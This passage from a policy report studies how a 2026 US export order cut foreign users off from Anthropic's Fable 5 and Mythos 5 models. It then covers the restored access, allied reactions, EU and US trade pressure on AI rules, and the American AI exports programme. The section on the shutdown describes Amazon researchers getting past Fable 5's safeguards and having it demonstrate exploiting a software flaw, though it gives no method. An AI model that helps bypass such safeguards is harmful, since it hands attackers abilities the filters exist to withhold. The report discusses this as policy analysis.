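A ban would not affect copies already downloaded, so a state that has stored the weights would keep its fallback but receive no improved versions. It could still use open models from the United States or Europe, such as Llama or those of the French company Mistral, though they might be less capable. A state that relied on a hosting service would be more exposed, particularly if the United States also restricted Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington was reportedly considering such restrictions in July, and that the US government's decisions could affect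 both a dependent state's American model and its Chinese fallback. Storing the weights before any restriction costs little compared with buying the chips to run them.

### How this compares with a phone network

A model is easier to replace than a radio network. Britain gave its phone companies more than seven years to remove Huawei from 5G, while the Pentagon changed models in about eight months. Changing models requires no work on masts or in streets, and a ministry can send the same questions to the old and new models for a few weeks before it switches. The new model may also be cheaper, as it was for Lindy AI. Many companies run the same open-weight models, so a buyer has far more choice than a phone company looking for a supplier other than Ericsson, Nokia or Huawei.

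The chips are harder to replace. Britain could remove Huawei because two suppliers from friendly European countries made similar equipment. A state that wants to replace American AI chips has no comparable alternative, since China does not make enough to meet its own demand. Buying spare chips reduces the danger only for a while, because the state will eventually need newer ones.

A cut-off also takes effect faster with AI than with telecom equipment, since a model served from abroad can stop working the same day. A phone company can use replacement radios for seven or eight years, but a government that stores an open model has to keep replacing it with newer ones to keep up with the hackers it is defending against.

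## When a supplier's government cuts off a model

Before June 2026, governments had interrupted foreign customers' access to software several times, usually through sanctions on a person, company or country. But the American order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic, within hours, to withdraw its two most capable models from every user in the world.

### Earlier cut-offs of cloud services

In October 2019 the American software company Adobe announced that it would close all accounts in Venezuela to comply with a US executive order against the country's government. It gave customers about three weeks' notice, then dropped the plan after getting a US licence to continue.

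The best-known case, which is disputed, began in February 2025, when President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had lost access but said it had never stopped serving the court. It did not say whether it or the court had closed the account. That autumn the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

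The order can come from a government other than the supplier's own. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services. Microsoft is an American company, but it acted on the EU's decision, presumably because it had too much business in Europe to risk breaking the rules there.

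### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, for defending their systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests that might help an attacker. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

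Amazon, which has invested at least US$13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a way past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials pressed Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

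Anthropic kept the models running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model anywhere, including in the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and breaking it could bring criminal penalties. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

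The reported times suggest that officials set the 90-minute deadline in the earlier phone call, when they wanted the company to withdraw the models voluntarily. Some later accounts treat it as the deadline for obeying the letter. A voluntary withdrawal would have removed the models for Americans too, which is relevant to whether the government was targeting foreigners.

### What the two sides said about the danger

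David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's account the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. The administration had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. Officials had asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, Digital Today reported. At least five other companies contacted senior officials before the shutdown.

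Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The technique Anthropic had seen was narrow and uncovered a few simple flaws, all of them already known. After Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, it published evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

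The company ran these tests itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, thought the government's response was out of proportion. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking for an end to the controls. The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading. The government has not published a technical evaluation. On the public evidence, this bypass probably gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

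That does not resolve the government's concern. Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking ability from the public, so even a harmless bypass could be a sign that a worse one existed. Anthropic itself expected that someone would probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It planned to make bypasses narrow or expensive, and to monitor use so that it could stop attacks quickly. Whether that is good enough for a model on general release is a judgement about acceptable risk, which testing one bypass cannot settle.

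According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no developer can build these yet. If officials did require them, the government would have had the same grounds for withdrawing any model with similar abilities.

### The South Korean phone company

Relations between Anthropic and the security agencies were already strained. Several weeks before the order, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic then added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, Anthropic did not promptly tell the authorities, who found that the longer list included a South Korean phone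 company they suspected of links to China.

Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom is South Korea's largest mobile operator and led the training of the country's own open model. The White House asked Anthropic to end SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so at once. A source close to Anthropic confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had received and followed such a request about a global telecom company, but did not name the company.

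The evidence of SK Telecom's ties to China is thin. The company earned about US$1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. In 2006 it bought US$1 billion of bonds in the state-owned operator China Unicom, which became a stake of about 6.6 percent that it sold in 2009. It still has an investment worth roughly US$17 million in a joint venture with China Unicom. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests in chips and energy. SK Telecom denies any links with China, and there is no public evidence that it passed on anything from Mythos.

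The reports of earlier concern are therefore credible, though the suspicion is unproven. The Washington Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's warning may have given officials a reason to use a measure they were already considering. According to Wired, however, the White House had not threatened export controls when it asked Anthropic to remove the Korean company.

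The episode also showed that a government can cut off a customer quietly, without a published order or formal finding. The White House asked the supplier to remove SK Telecom, a phone company in an allied country, from a cybersecurity programme, and the supplier did. SK Telecom could protest to newspapers, but it had no decision to appeal.

### How export law reached a chatbot

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately and notifies one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop American companies from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish these letters, including this one.

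Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this kind of diversion, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

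Treating the use of a model as an export was new. Someone who uses Fable 5 in Paris never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

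The breadth of the order was also new. The licence requirement applied to every foreigner, whereas the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries. No earlier control had treated the model itself as the restricted item. The Biden administration had written a rule on exporting model weights, but the Trump administration had abandoned it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still finds the legal framework plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. If so, giving those instructions to a foreigner would be an export. The government could then defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, but only if the model's filters could not reliably block such answers. On this argument, the order's legality depends largely on disputed facts about the safeguards.

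Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He pointed out that American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it designates an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked for the technical evidence and the conditions for restoring access.

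Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court decided whether export law covers the remote use of a model, so the department can argue again that it does.

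### The terms on which access returned

Two weeks after the order, on 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he did not mention Fable 5, and that foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get either model.

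The department lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for reinstatement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion, but its description matches the quoted terms.

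In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised American agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised staff and computing power for the tests. These promises build on nearly two years of cooperation, but they now accompany a letter that threatens new controls if the company breaks them.

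Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company said the government's testers agreed that its safeguards, old and new, were extremely strong. Users in Seoul or Paris got back a slightly different product, with changes that Anthropic had worked out with the American government.

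Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners, and ENISA could not test the model until September. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had weakened allies' cyber defences.

The government also influenced other companies. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licences. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, and on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI's decision supports this view because the government got a restricted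 release without issuing a public order.

### A kill switch or a clumsy safety measure?

Many politicians in Europe took the order as proof that the United States can switch off a technology its allies need. French politicians from the far right to the far left used it to argue for technological independence, and the MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch". On this reading, it hardly matters why Washington acted, because users abroad lost a service overnight over a dispute they had no part in and had no way to get it back.

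In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, instead attributes the order's nationality rule to the law that the government used. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and they seemed content when Americans lost them too. He still criticised the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by the threat they posed. A French specialist defending a hospital lost access, while the order placed no restriction on an American criminal.

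He argues that no other American law would have worked as quickly. The president can use emergency economic powers only after declaring an emergency about a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them withdraw them. No agency can recall software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against unsafe medicines. The government used export law because it was available, and export law applies to foreigners. Similarly, in the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it at home.

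Christakis makes a good case that the government did not set out to punish Europe. His reading is less convincing for the period after 26 June, when more than 100 American institutions could use Mythos 5 while its foreign partners had to wait. By then the government was choosing which users to trust, and it started with American ones. This may not have been hostile, since it knew those organisations better, but allied banks and phone companies still had weaker defences than their American counterparts.

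According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with such orders. If it can reliably separate foreign users from American ones, the next order might also affect Americans less, or cut off foreigners alone. Foreign users could then lose the support of American customers, who had an interest in a quick settlement in June and one of whom sued.

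The two readings call for different precautions. If the order was mainly about safety, allied governments could reduce the risk of another order by helping to test models and agreeing with Washington on when a bypass is serious enough to justify withdrawal. If Washington might use access as leverage, such agreements would offer little protection, and fallbacks such as a stored copy of an open-weight model would matter more. A government that cannot tell which reading is right has reason to take both precautions, since keeping a fallback does not prevent cooperation.

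### Allied reactions and the Snowden affair

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. A European Commission spokesman said it showed the need for more technological independence, but added that European measures should not discriminate against partners. Christakis warned against claiming that Europe was better off without the models, because European hospitals and banks could use them to find flaws before attackers did.

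*Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls in South Korea to develop a domestic model and to use the country's position in the chip supply chain as leverage. Samsung and SK hynix are among the largest suppliers of the chips that AI hardware needs, which gives South Korea an advantage that most recipient states lack. But carrying out a threat to withhold those chips would hurt two of the country's most important companies.

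Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the June order damaged trust in American technology much as those revelations did. President Obama had reassured Americans that the PRISM surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for local providers, and Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a European internet. Kerry thinks an order that sorted people by nationality sent allies the same message, just as Washington was trying to persuade them to buy its AI stack.

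The comparison is useful, although the two cases involve different powers. Snowden revealed surveillance, which Farrell and Newman would call a panopticon effect, while the June order used a chokepoint to cut off access. Surveillance can go on for years without customers noticing, but users of Fable 5 noticed the loss that evening.

The aftermath of the Snowden affair also suggests that anger alone does not make customers leave. The Obama administration declassified documents, set up an independent review and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's top court still struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. American companies nevertheless dominate the world's cloud market. Europeans mostly responded with lawsuits and new rules rather than leaving American suppliers en masse, and the same may happen with AI. But a cut-off could have a stronger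 effect, because it gives customers a practical reason to pay for a second supplier even if they trust the first.

### Who had a say in June

The US government stopped two closed models everywhere by sending a letter to one company. Anthropic complied in less than five hours and could restore service just as quickly. Other governments could have blocked the models within their own borders, but none could have kept them running. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so Britain knew more about the model than most countries did, but it could not keep the model available.

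A small group took part in the decision. Bessent, Lutnick and a few other officials negotiated with Amodei in three phone calls. Amazon supplied the warning, and Anthropic chose how to comply. Amazon's role was awkward because it is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its models, but nothing public suggests that Jassy expected an export ban. There is no sign that anyone consulted or warned an allied government. The American legislators asked their questions six days later.

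Anthropic also shaped the outcome. It refused the request to withdraw the models voluntarily. When the order came, it had no way to check users' nationality, so a restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. A company that already verified its customers' identity might have kept serving Americans. How a supplier identifies its users can therefore determine which countries lose a service, and recipient governments rarely have any influence over that.

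The US government had far less power over other developers' models. The order did not cover Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that reproduced Fable 5's demonstration in Anthropic's tests.

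## Imposing rules on a foreign AI supplier

A government that cannot keep a foreign model running may still be able to set rules for it while it runs. It can require companies to follow its rules as a condition of selling in its market, regulate the machines and users on its own territory, or include requirements in the contracts it signs as a customer. How effective each power is depends on how the model reaches the country.

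### Market, territory and contract

A government that controls *market access* can make a foreign company choose between complying and leaving. Italy has used this power twice, with different results. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training. In January 2025 the authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told it that European law did not apply to the company. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so Italians could still use the model through other companies or run it themselves.

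Companies give up more by leaving a large market than a small one, so the EU can demand audits of foreign developers and a small state usually can't. The country also loses something if the company leaves. In the invented example of the easily replaced model, that loss is 15, so the government could reasonably insist on any rule worth more than 15.

*Territorial* power covers the people and machines inside the country, wherever the model was made. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan among the high-risk uses. According to Uuk, some organisations will have to assess how such systems affect people's fundamental rights before using them and send the results to a national authority. A bank has this kind of duty whether its model comes from California or Beijing. Telecom law similarly puts pressure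 on the operator because the vendor is out of reach, and both approaches have the same weakness. The bank can stop using a model it doesn't understand, but it can't make the developer hand over its training records.

Through a *contract*, a government can ask a supplier for almost anything, including usage logs, notice of updates and the right to test each version. But the terms cover only the government's own use, and the supplier can refuse them. Even the Pentagon could not get Anthropic to drop its two conditions on how the military used Claude.

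| How the model arrives | Market access | Territory | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served from abroad | The state can block the service, and the company can leave | Covers users, but not the servers | Covers the government's own use, if the company agrees |
| Hosted in the country by a foreign company | Stronger, because the company also has a data centre to lose | Covers users and the data centre | Strongest before the company starts building |
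| Run locally from published weights | Weak, because copies remain if the developer leaves | Covers whoever runs the model | Covers the firm that installs it, while the developer's licence is usually fixed |

A small state has the most power over models that its own companies and ministries run, and the least over chatbots that its citizens use through foreign websites.

### American objections to European rules

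The Trump administration criticised the EU early on for putting safety ahead of innovation, and Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 set a confrontational tone, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Since then, the US has put the most pressure on two laws about online platforms. The Digital Markets Act sets competition rules for the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act covers illegal and harmful content. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* describes American visa measures as perhaps the most direct action against the EU over the Digital Markets Act. In October 2026 Politico reported, in a passage quoted by Penfrat (2026), that Washington had again warned it would not lower tariffs on European steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act.

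On 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned to users, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". An EU delegation was then in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue, which the two sides expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity.

Two days before Regnier spoke, however, the Council gave final approval to a simplified version of the EU's AI law, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights was due to start in August 2026 but now starts on 2 December 2027. The revision also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The start date of the rules for frontier models did not change.

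The delay suited American companies, but Airbus, ASML and other large European firms had also asked for one, so the delay is weak evidence that American pressure worked. The part of the law that matters most to American frontier developers was not delayed.

The platform laws are more exposed to American trade pressure. The European Parliament approved the EU's trade deal with the United States by 440 votes to 151 in June, and Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, described the laws' survival as an unanswered question. The Commission declined to comment on Politico's October report, and there is no public sign that it has agreed to soften enforcement.

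Concessions may not end the pressure either. The EU had already narrowed its laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains after businesses complained, but in August the United States said the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

Some European officials expect American policy to move towards Europe's. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued in September that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping a weakened president would be easier to persuade.

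### What the new trade agreements say

The United States has also negotiated limits on digital regulation with countries that have far less bargaining power than the EU. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to stop the EU's rules from spreading, since Washington can't make Brussels repeal them. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), compiled by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, quotes the clauses from agreements with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan.

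All ten agreements bar the partner, in nearly the same words, from requiring American companies to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business there. All ten also make an exception that lets a regulator require a company to preserve and hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, as long as there are safeguards against leaks.

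Public Citizen, an American consumer group, correctly says the Indonesian agreement bars Indonesia from making reviews of algorithms and source code by regulators and independent experts a condition for market access. An exception still lets Indonesia examine a company's code once it has opened a particular case, but Indonesia could not easily demand the continuous inspection that Britain got from Huawei.

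The clauses don't mention AI models and fit them awkwardly. The ban would probably cover a model's weights as proprietary knowledge, but the exception names only source code and algorithms. A regulator investigating an accident could argue that the ban doesn't apply, because asking for weights in a single case is not a condition for doing business. The texts don't settle the point. The exception largely repeats the wording of the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which negotiators wrote before weights were a concern. The EU's rules for its AI Office, by contrast, list weights explicitly.

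Malaysia kept the most freedom to regulate. It can require access to software used in critical infrastructure, where that is necessary to keep the infrastructure working, and can make companies modify code to comply with its laws. Malaysia's clause also exempts government purchases, as do the clauses for Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador and Indonesia. CCIA says most of the agreements have this exemption, but it does not appear in the clauses CCIA quotes for the other five countries. Those governments would have to argue that a requirement in a public tender is not a condition for doing business in the country.

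Each partner also promises not to discriminate against American digital products and, except in Bangladesh's case, digital services. Public Citizen expects this to block AI regulation even when a rule applies equally to companies from every country. The agreements don't say this explicitly, but they don't exclude that reading. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) notes that the agreements leave unclear whether a discriminatory effect is enough or a government must have intended to discriminate. Malaysia's agreement adds a footnote affirming its right to regulate in the public interest.

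A few commitments are more specific:

- Indonesia must exempt American companies from local content requirements.
- Bangladesh must stop requiring online services to give the authorities their encryption keys.
- Malaysia must repeal or permanently suspend a directive that sent all traffic for the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, through local servers. Governments can use such servers to block a foreign website, though they have other ways of doing so.

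None of the agreements takes effect until both sides have completed their domestic procedures. *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, a guide by the law firm DFDL, describes the Indonesian agreement as "live but contested", with ratification still pending. The agreement may already have had an effect. Tech Policy Press' *How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation* reports that five days after the two countries signed it in February 2026, a member of the Indonesian committee that oversees platforms' obligations to news publishers said the rules would change from mandatory to voluntary.

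In the enforcement clauses that CCIA quotes, no independent court decides disputes. A party that thinks the other has broken the agreement should seek consultations when practicable, then "take action in accordance with its law". Most of the agreements also specify that they do not prevent new tariffs for reasons such as national security, so a country that accepts the limits on its regulation gets no firm protection from tariffs in return.

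### Trade pressure again

Most of the pressure over telecom rules came through trade in other goods, and the same is true of AI so far. Sweden and the Faroe Islands had to consider their exports to China, and the EU has to consider its steel exports. There is no public evidence that Washington has threatened to withhold a model to make a government change its AI rules. The June order came without any demand on foreign governments. Threatening to withhold a model would probably frighten other customers, as a similar threat would have in telecom.

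The United Arab Emirates is a partial exception. It had kept Huawei even though that meant giving up American fighter jets, but it accepted limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for American AI technology. In this case, Washington used the technology itself as leverage. One likely reason for the difference is that Huawei could supply a good phone network, while nobody outside the United States could supply enough advanced chips. The Emirati concession was about its choice of partners, though, and there is no sign that it also gave up any AI safety rule.

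The trade agreements also affect policy earlier than the telecom threats did. China usually objected once a government was considering a ban on Huawei, which sometimes made the dispute public. A government that has signed a clause on source code may never draft a testing rule, in which case the effect of the pressure would be hidden.

The tariffs behind the agreements have become less secure. In February the US Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs that Washington had used as its main threat, and President Trump reimposed tariffs under a different law. The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) predicts that the technology clauses will last even if the tariff provisions weaken. Indonesia could then remain bound by those clauses after losing some of the tariff relief it got in return.

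### Guaranteed access and a say in the decision

Dependent states also want some protection against losing access to foreign AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend standing assurances like those governments negotiate for energy and defence supplies. The supplier state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before imposing restrictions, exempt some of their users and offer a remedy if it broke these commitments. Buyers of an American export package could also ask for an enforceable guarantee of continuity and a right to buy a fallback.

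No government is publicly known to have obtained such a guarantee for a frontier model. The closest thing to a formal ranking of allies was the Biden administration's abandoned rule on exporting model weights. The rule would also have given 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips and capped chip sales to most other countries.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that governments should include trusted partners when they decide how to control such technologies, so that both sides have similar standards instead of "something that gets imposed". Chatham House regards the country as an example of aligning with the United States from a position of strength, since it was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American programme to build very large AI data centres. Even so, nothing public indicates that Washington has given the Emirates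 a vote or a right to advance notice, and they lost access to Fable 5 in June at the same time as everyone else.

### Acting together

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom to choose. Siyi Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, proposes small groups of countries with complementary strengths, such as money, chips or skilled testers. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a supercomputer set up in India in 2026 with Emirati finance, though its chips were still American.

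Pooling could help small countries more with regulation than with hardware. Suppose a developer earns $3 million a year in each of ten small countries, and preparing for one country's safety tests costs it $5 million a year. It would withdraw from any country that required the tests on its own. If all ten adopted the same tests and accepted one set of results, the developer would pay $5 million to keep $30 million. The countries could also share testers, who are scarce even in Britain and the EU. A joint purchase would work in much the same way, since a contract big enough to matter to the supplier could include access to logs and notice of updates.

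Some of the American trade agreements could complicate this. Malaysia and Cambodia must consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", and Indonesia must "communicate" with Washington. Guatemala, Bangladesh and Taiwan could lose their agreements if they sign certain digital trade deals. Taiwan's restriction covers only deals with countries that American law lists as adversaries, such as China, while Guatemala's text refers to "certain countries". An arrangement to share test results need not be a trade agreement, but a government worried about tariffs might still ask Washington first.

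Broader proposals are at an early stage. European civil society groups have asked EU leaders to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, an idea from Canada. Virkkunen says the EU is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure critical minerals, chips and other parts of the AI supply chain. The EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while the American order still kept their citizens from using Anthropic's two best models. Membership did not bring quick access, since ENISA could not test Mythos until September. South Korea had been a member since the group's launch in December 2025, but Anthropic removed SK Telecom from its cybersecurity programme when the White House asked.

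The group may still help its members in other ways, for example by giving them earlier warning of shortages or a regular channel to American officials. But it mainly covers the supply of inputs for AI and gives members no right to the finished models. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica and work with American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI to governments that want an alternative to the largest American companies, so it would benefit from that approach.

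### Would a promise hold in a crisis?

A guarantee of continued access matters most when the supplier state has a strong reason to break it. An American guarantee would probably contain an exception for national security, as the trade agreements do for tariffs, and Washington cited national security to justify the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with Europe's doubts about GPS, but they think assurances about AI are even less credible, because private companies control the models and have obligations to their shareholders, creditors and home government.

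The main reply is that suppliers need foreign customers. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign customers is expensive and makes rival products more attractive. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this but point out that the June order overrode Anthropic's commercial interest.

Foreign revenue can still shorten a cut-off, because it gives the company a reason to press its government for a quick settlement. The June controls ended after 18 days, but Anthropic had made several commitments by then and American organisations had regained access first, so there is little evidence that lost foreign sales mattered.

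A promise is harder to withdraw when the recipient already holds something of value. BT's escrow arrangement for Huawei's software is a precedent. A developer could in principle deposit a closed model's weights with a trusted party in an allied country, for use only if the service stopped. That party would need enough chips to run the model and strong enough security to prevent its theft. The developer would probably also need permission from its own government, which could refuse under the export law it used in June.

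## What an exporting state can see and stop abroad

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models. It also runs a programme, ordered by President Trump in July 2025, to sell American AI abroad. If the programme succeeds, more governments will run public services on American chips and models, and American officials will have more say over who gets them. That would not in itself let officials see how the systems behave after delivery.

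### What the American programme requires

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies applied in groups, or consortia, that each had to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. American officials would show the approved packages to foreign buyers as a menu, and buyers could choose some layers without taking the whole package.

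Most of the conditions concern nationality. The company leading a consortium must be American. American content should make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, though the department can approve less. Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. A consortium can use a foreign open-weight model if an American company adapts and supports it, but not a Chinese one. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model for a package sold in its own country.

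No condition requires anyone to test a model, report accidents or misuse, or monitor the model once customers are using it. Applicants did have to describe their privacy and security measures, and officials weigh cybersecurity when choosing packages. Those measures protect a system from intruders but would not reveal that a model gives ordinary users dangerous advice. Applicants also had to explain who would own, operate and support the system, so officials can at least work out who will probably hold the logs.

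The department could have asked companies for more, since applying is voluntary. In return, it may introduce them to foreign governments, review their export licences sooner and refer them to federal lenders. But it guarantees neither a licence nor a loan, so companies might have ignored a programme that asked for much more.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The business software company Salesforce, for example, will offer AI agents that run on its own cloud, so an American company would still operate much of the system after the sale. On 30 November the department opened a second track, in which companies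 can seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program. In September President Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the department's recent notices, "SI" means AI.

### Chip licences and rented computers

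The Commerce Department has more power over chips than over packages. For many destinations, a company needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips, and it has to tell the department who will receive them and why. Officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. They learn most before the shipment, while the buyer still needs the licence.

A data centre complicates this because its owner rents the chips to others. In 2024 the Biden administration set up a scheme to give trusted data centres quicker access to American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, describes the scheme in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host government had to promise to keep the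 technology safe.

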